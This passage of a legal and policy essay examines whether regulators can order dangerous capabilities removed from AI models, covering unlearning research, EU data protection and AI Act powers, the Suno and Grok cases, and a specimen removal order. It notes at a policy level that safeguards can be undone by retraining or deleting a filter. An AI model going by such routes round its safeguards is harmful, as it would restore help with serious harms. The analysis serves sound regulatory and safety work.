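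A capability, unlike a stored document, also depends on the user. A model might give someone information that is harmless by itself but completes what they already know. Shumailov and colleagues raise the reverse case, in which the user supplies a harmless premise and the model derives something harmful from it, and ask who should then bear responsibility. Data protection law has dealt with a similar problem, since the comments that the Single Resolution Board sent to Deloitte could be personal data for one organisation and not for the other, depending on who had the list of codes. A capability test could likewise state whose abilities it assumes, but there are many more possible combinations of user and prior knowledge than organisations that might hold a list.

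### Deleting a source and deleting a skill

Triantafillou and colleagues show why removing a text may leave a skill intact. They imagine a model trained to recognise shapes, and a request to remove two circles and a star from its training data. After retraining without them, the model still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star, because there are few other stars. They call this "untraining", since it reverses the effect of particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for the larger task of producing a model like one that never trained on any circle or star.

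For a dangerous capability, the larger task requires finding, or at least defining, every text that contributes to it. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that this is often impossible in practice. They add that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to remove, and they exclude such abilities from their definition.

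Yoon and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use the terms the other way round. They reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of training data, and prefer other names, such as alignment or suppression, for controlling dangerous behaviour. One expert could therefore read a statute requiring a developer to "unlearn" something as an order to remove a text, and another could read it as an order to remove a skill. Yoon and colleagues separate the two mainly because a dataset defines the goal of deletion, whereas a policy on what the model should and should not do defines the goal of controlling its behaviour. Somebody also has to decide how much such a policy covers. A ban on help with bomb-making might cover only detailed instructions, or also much of ordinary chemistry, and the training data does not determine which is right.

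*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also considers privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because that use involves identifiable data points rather than broad abilities. These papers are not fully independent, since Triantafillou, Shumailov and Hayes worked on both this one and the paper by Bogen and colleagues. But their arguments rest mostly on definitions and examples, which readers can check for themselves.

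The objection is weaker for abilities that depend on a narrow body of text. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with filtered biology text showed that deleting sources can weaken a skill if the developer deletes enough of them. An order also need not name any sources. The Munich court told Suno to stop storing six songs in its model and let the company choose the method, and an order about a capability could similarly specify only the result. The court would then not have to list texts, but it would be harder to tell when the developer had complied, because six songs are easier to identify than every way of giving dangerous help.

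### Voices, songs and borrowed skills

The strongest support for the argument comes from abilities tied to one person or work. The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice can never be anonymous. Such a model can produce sentences the person never spoke, so its output isn't a copy of any recording. Here the EDPB treats a model built to have a certain ability as necessarily containing personal data.

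Reciting a song is an even simpler case, because the ability and the content are almost the same thing. A model that can produce the lyrics of "Männer" without seeing them in the prompt must have the words in some form, and if it loses the words it can no longer recite them. The Munich order therefore applies to one ability of Suno's model, producing six particular songs, and does not prevent it from writing other pop songs in the style of the 1980s.

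These examples show that the line between data and skill is gradual, but skills still fall on different sides of it. A voice belongs to one identifiable speaker and comes from known recordings. Triantafillou and colleagues class an artistic style with behaviours rather than individual examples, because a model that unlearns a style should lose it even in pictures it was never shown. General skill in biology is even harder to trace to a single source. Reciting the restricted manual is like reciting a song, so the case for treating that hazardous capability as stored data is good. The case is poor for working out the manual's content, which is like general skill in biology.

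Yoon and colleagues describe another case in between, which they call a derived capability. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step maths solutions written by a competitor's model, and the developer's model becomes better at maths in general. Even if it later refuses to repeat the solutions, it keeps that improvement. Yoon and colleagues would test it on new problems and compare it with a model that never trained on the solutions. If the comparison model lacks the improvement, properly deleting the data should remove it from the developer's model.

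Data-based rules can thus apply to a skill that a model gained from unlawful material. But if a model trained without that material is equally good at maths, the developer may keep the skill. This is fair in a dispute over copied solutions. In a case about weapons, though, the same rule would let a developer keep a dangerous ability because the model could have gained it lawfully.

### Borrowing the standard of proof

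The European test's method may be more useful than its idea of what a model contains. Under the test, the developer has to prove its case about what people could obtain from a model by reasonable means. A law on hazardous capabilities could use the same method without treating a capability as data. The developer would have to show that the likelihood of someone getting substantial dangerous help by reasonable means was insignificant.

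The anonymity test would need some changes before it could be applied to capabilities. A model fails the anonymity test if it exposes a single person, because each person has rights. If a model failed a capability test whenever it gave one person one useful fact, no general-purpose model could pass. The requirement of substantial help avoids this, but someone has to decide how much help is substantial.

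An output can be good evidence that a model contains something but poor evidence that the model reliably provides it. In the Suno case, GEMA's evidence for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" came from 176 identical prompts. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the court still found the song in the model. But the court rejected GEMA's separate claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing.

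When someone seeks dangerous help from a model, the number of attempts matters less than whether they can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer and 175 plausible wrong ones. An expert may find the correct one quickly, while a beginner picking at random has a 1 in 176 chance of choosing it. The EDPB's example of the salary estimates, only one of which is accurate, relies on the same point. *Foundational Challenges* distinguishes between capabilities that are absent, partly present and robustly present. A legal test could use these categories if it specified the users and tasks they apply to.

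### The power to order removal

The fourth premise fails under the laws discussed so far, even if a model holds the capability. Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities order the erasure of personal data. The Munich court could act because GEMA had rights in particular songs, and American copyright law provides for the destruction of infringing copies and the means of making them. None of these laws lets anyone order the removal of a capability because it is dangerous. An authority that used its data protection powers against the model that had never seen the manual would have no personal data to order erased.

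One reason not to stretch the existing powers is that removing an ability may affect everyone who uses it lawfully, while erasing Brandvold's page affects little besides what the model can output about her. Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare the idea to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the belief that one can build a computer able to run every program except the harmful ones. A legislature can weigh the effect on lawful users against the danger, but a data protection authority has no mandate to decide how capable a model should be in biology or chemistry.

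A legislature could create the missing power, and take its standard of proof from the EDPB, without adopting the first three premises. It could outlaw offering a model that gives substantial help with specified kinds of serious harm, and let an authority order the developer to end that help or withdraw the model. The authority would have to prove what the model enables people to do, but would not have to decide whether its weights store anything.

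## What a legal order to remove a capability has to specify

A legislature that wants this power could model part of it on the EU's AI Act, which already lets the European Commission test a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) and require its developer to take it off the market. The Commission does not have to show that the weights store anything.

### Testing and recall under the AI Act

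Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, if the information the office has gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate models to investigate "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

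The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may then request from the developer:

- steps to meet the Act's general duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission. Neither article mentions removing a capability. The Commission could ask a developer to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, and the developer might respond with a filter, new weights or stricter control over who may use the model. Article 93 also sets no separate threshold for a recall beyond "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission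 would have to decide in each case how much danger justifies one.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

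The procedural rules are more specific than the Act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot record what the testers try. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so the Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has met all its obligations.

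### The Grok images

The response to sexualised images made with Grok is a recent example of how regulators deal with an unwanted ability. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An Irish data protection inquiry into the images followed in February. Opening an investigation does not by itself oblige a company to change its product.

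Earlier in January, X had limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. It then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In the announcement, X described restrictions on what users could do and did not mention any change to the model's weights. A company can impose such restrictions entirely in the system around a model, so the case is not evidence that regulators can get a capability removed from the weights.

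An order to erase stored data would have been the wrong remedy, because the model need not hold anything about the person in the picture. When a user uploads a photograph of a colleague, the likeness comes from the photograph, and the model alters it using a general ability to edit pictures.

In July 2026 EU legislators addressed the ability directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 5 of the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. A company may not offer such a system if producing this material is its intended purpose. It also may not offer a system if both of these are true:

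1. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This ban is the closest existing law to a rule on removing a capability, but it does not require removal. Recital 12 leaves developers free to build the technical ability to generate images. The possible safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which affect the weights, as well as filters and limits on use, which don't. The AI Office would enforce the ban in Grok's case because X has built Grok into a platform that the EU classes as very large. If X's filters worked reliably, the Office could accept them without asking about the weights.

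An open-weight image generator that comes with a separate filter is harder to judge. Retraining it on thousands of pictures is probably a significant technical modification, so the publisher would not be responsible for what the retrained version can do. But if a user can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, that is surely not a significant modification, and the publisher would need safeguards in the weights. The recital takes account of open-source releases only in its discussion of corrective measures after someone has bypassed the safeguards.

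The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises legislators for rushing the bans through the wrong procedure. It also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. Any European removal order would have the same limit, because a developer could comply by withdrawing its model from the EU and selling it elsewhere.

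Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover a tool that somebody has fine-tuned for that purpose. It would not normally cover a general-purpose image generator that people misuse, because nobody made or adapted it to produce such images.

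### American state laws and the Amodei proposal

American state laws on the most advanced models mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The state can seek fines for breaches, but the law doesn't authorize any official to order a developer to change or withdraw a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

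In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wants governments to go much further. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules he proposes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called for mandatory testing in June. The November essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development.

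Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a proposal under which government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber and other risks. The government could block a release or a training run inside the company, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei prefers to block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safeguards, rather than cap developers' computing power. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

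An agency that stops a training run does not have to remove a capability from the weights, but it does have to predict what the model would be able to do. It may overestimate or underestimate this, and if it blocks a run that would have produced a safe model, nobody will find out. Testing the model at intervals during training would reduce the guesswork, because the agency could let the run continue until the model came close to the capability threshold.

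David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the reasoning that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they have a single family of models, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

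Fixed costs are a strong objection to testing every model, but a much weaker one to testing only models above a high capability threshold, as Amodei proposes. A $2 million safety trial would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model, but it would cost ten times as much as a custom model built for $200,000. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise, which a threshold could miss. A regulator could partly address this by testing an open-weight model once, together with the changes people are likely to make to it, and exempting ordinary customised versions from separate trials.

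Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could be stricter (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A model subject to a removal order could then pass the test in one state and fail it in another. If the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it can restrict users in the stricter state, but it can't do that if anyone can download the weights.

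### Dataset, weights or system

An order must specify whether the developer has to change the training dataset, the model's weights, or the system built around the model. Deleting part of a dataset is easy to check, but it doesn't change a model that has already been trained. An order to alter the weights commits the developer to methods that often suppress a capability only until someone trains the model a little more. For a hosted model, an order covering the system may be enough, as long as nobody steals the weights. Users of an open-weight model build their own systems, so the order has to cover the weights themselves.

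Under the laws on stored data, the choice also depends on what a court or authority thinks the weights contain. The table shows how far an order could reach under each of the four positions. None of the four bodies has ruled on an order to remove a capability, so the table is inferred from their reasoning.

| Position | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner, 2024 (since abandoned) | The training dataset, and the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The weights are out of reach as a store of personal data. | The developer's dataset, and the inputs and outputs of each system that someone builds on the model. Nobody has to change the file. |
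| EDPB | The dataset, the system and, where proportionate, the weights | The same for the publisher. Other holders of the file need separate orders, if it contains personal data. |
| Munich Regional Court | Weights stored in Germany that hold a memorised work, and the offer of such a model to the German public | Copies of the file in Germany, and the offer of downloads there |
| High Court in London | No order against the weights on evidence like Getty's | The same. Whether a file that has memorised a work is an infringing copy is undecided. |

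The EDPB's position allows the broadest orders, because under it an authority can have a whole model erased for unlawful training. But none of the four positions would support an order based only on danger. To issue one, an authority needs a law such as Article 93 of the AI Act.

### How much ability may remain, and against whose efforts

No test can prove that an ability is gone, so the order has to state how much may remain. The European Union's amended Article 5 sets no numerical limit. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This wording lets the standard rise as methods improve, but developers have little idea whether their models will pass.

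A number is clearer, though expensive to check. Suppose the order allows a hosted model to give dangerous help in at most one attempt in 1,000. If the true rate is exactly that, the chance of seeing no success in 3,000 attempts is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If an order allows at most one success per 1,000 attempts to elicit the removed capability, a tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the model meets the limit. Someone who makes 700 attempts on a model that only just complies still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company that hosts its model can close the accounts of people who keep trying. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, so its model would need a far lower success rate.

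The order must also specify whom the safeguards have to stop. Article 5 covers only foreseeable misuse without significant technical modification. The EDPB's test for personal data is stricter, since it covers all means reasonably likely to be used, including by criminals. The Article 5 approach is defensible for images that many people would make if it were easy, because stopping casual misuse prevents most of the harm. It would be a poor choice for biological weapons, where one capable group could cause a catastrophe and would be willing to spend a week retraining a model.

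### Testers, deadlines and copies

A developer knows its model best and has the strongest reason to report success, so somebody else should run the decisive tests. The European Commission's procedural rules offer a workable template. When it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or staff between the expert and a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the choice. These rules could leave few candidates, since many people who know how to test advanced models are employed by or under contract to the companies that make them.

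Testers also need legal protection, because a successful test produces what the law forbids. Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation allows for such protection where national law does, and mentions testing whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material. An order about biological weapons would need a similar provision and rules on who may keep the results.

Passing a test once is not enough if an easier attack appears the following month. The Commission may reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested prove ineffective, or if the risks from a model change significantly. Reopening works for a company that can quickly replace its model, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to meet a higher standard at release.

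Under the EU AI Act, anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is its provider, "whether for payment or free", as the European Commission explains. But the Act defines a recall as a measure to get an AI system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these. It can only take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same.

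The order has to specify separately which fine-tuned descendants of the model it covers. If it names only one file, the developer can escape it by changing a few weights and renaming the result. An order covering every model derived from the original would also cover thousands of harmless ones, such as a version that a hospital has trained to summarise letters. A more precise order would cover a descendant only if it still has the prohibited ability, with a presumption that it does until somebody has tested it or a very similar version.

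### A specimen order

Suppose an invented company, Fennmark, offers its model Fennmark 4 as a chatbot and also as a download. An authority with the necessary powers finds that the model gives substantial help with producing dangerous pathogens. Its order might read:

1. From 1 March 2027, Fennmark may not offer Fennmark 4, or any system using it, in the EU if the model gives substantial help with producing a pathogen on the attached list.
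2. Help is substantial if, in a controlled trial with harmless substitute tasks, the success rate of biology graduates is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than with a search engine alone.
3. In the trial of the chatbot, participants may use any prompt. In the trial of the download, experts may first retrain the model at a cost of up to $100,000.
4. A laboratory chosen by the authority shall test the exact versions that Fennmark intends to offer. Fennmark shall keep the old weights in secure storage until the authority permits their deletion.
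5. The laboratory shall repeat the trial every year, and whenever someone publishes a method of restoring the ability.
6. Fennmark shall stop distributing the present download, notify all known recipients, and not release any model derived from Fennmark 4 until it has passed the same trial.

The order lets Fennmark choose between retraining, filtering and withdrawal, and it doesn't require a finding about what the weights store. It could still fail in several ways.

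The trial in clause 2 may be too small to detect a real difference. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with a search engine and 20% with the model. A standard statistical test would detect that difference less than a third of the time with 50 people in each group, and about four times in five with 200. The order also doesn't specify whether Fennmark must prove that its model is safe or the authority must prove that it is dangerous. An unclear result would count against whichever side has the burden of proof, so Fennmark would want the smallest possible trial if that burden fell on the authority.

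Comparing Fennmark 4 only with a search engine leaves out other companies' chatbots. If one of these gives the same help, removing the capability from Fennmark 4 may make little difference to public safety, so Fennmark would argue that the comparison group should have access to them. But then every company could point to the others' models to avoid acting first. A better rule would keep the search engine as the baseline and require the authority to proceed against all comparable models at the same time.

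Clause 3 sets a fixed budget, although attacks become cheaper. If the cost of restoring the ability halves every year, an attack that costs $800,000 today will cost $100,000 in three years. The chatbot's yearly tests would catch this. People who downloaded the file at the start would simply keep a model that no longer passes. To cover five years at that rate, the download would have to withstand retraining at a cost of:

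$100,000 × 2⁵ = $3.2 million

Few developers could show that today, since the strongest published defences have withstood only modest amounts of further training.

Clause 6 does not bind third parties, so someone who has already downloaded Fennmark 4 can publish a retrained version under another name or train a different model on its answers. The authority could act against that person only if it could find them and had jurisdiction over them. The order also applies only in the EU, so Fennmark could keep offering the same file from a website outside the EU that European users can easily reach.

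### Removal compared with the alternatives

For a hosted model, filters and limits on access usually do more good than an attempt to alter the weights. The operator can install them in days, improve them after each failure and apply them differently to different users. Their main cost is that they block people with legitimate questions. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million biology questions, of which 200 are dangerous. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block:

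200 × 0.99 = 198 dangerous questions

999,800 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless questions

About 98% of the blocked questions would be harmless, even though the filter is very accurate. Many would come from students and medical researchers. The operator can block fewer harmless questions by giving checked laboratories access without the filter. It cannot do this if it has removed the knowledge from the only version of the model.

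Removing a capability from the weights is worth the extra burden when filters cannot protect the public, as with any model whose weights the developer intends to publish. The same may be true of a hosted model so dangerous that theft of its weights would be a disaster. Anthropic keeps its weights private, but it considered theft a serious enough risk to help justify a delay. Lotz reports that it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment.

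Withdrawal is the surest remedy for a hosted model, but every user loses every function. An authority could reasonably order it for a short time while the developer works on a narrower remedy, much as the Italian authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and then set conditions for its return. Withdrawing an open-weight model stops only new downloads from the publisher. This may still be worthwhile in the first days after release, when few people have the file, but it achieves less as more people copy it.

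The order's effect on open release depends on how long the publisher remains responsible for the model. If the publisher were responsible indefinitely for whatever others did to the model, no careful company would release a capable one, and researchers and small businesses would depend on a few large providers. If adding a filter that anyone can delete were enough to end its responsibility, the order would achieve nothing. A workable compromise is to judge the publisher by what it could have known at release. It would have to show that realistic retraining does not restore the capability, with a margin for cheaper attacks. Anyone who later restored the capability and distributed the result would be responsible for that version.

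On present evidence, such a rule would prevent the open release of some capable models. Publishers could still release models that were never close to having the dangerous ability, or smaller ones trained on filtered data. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how much additional help the blocked models would have given, which a trial like the one in the specimen order is meant to measure.
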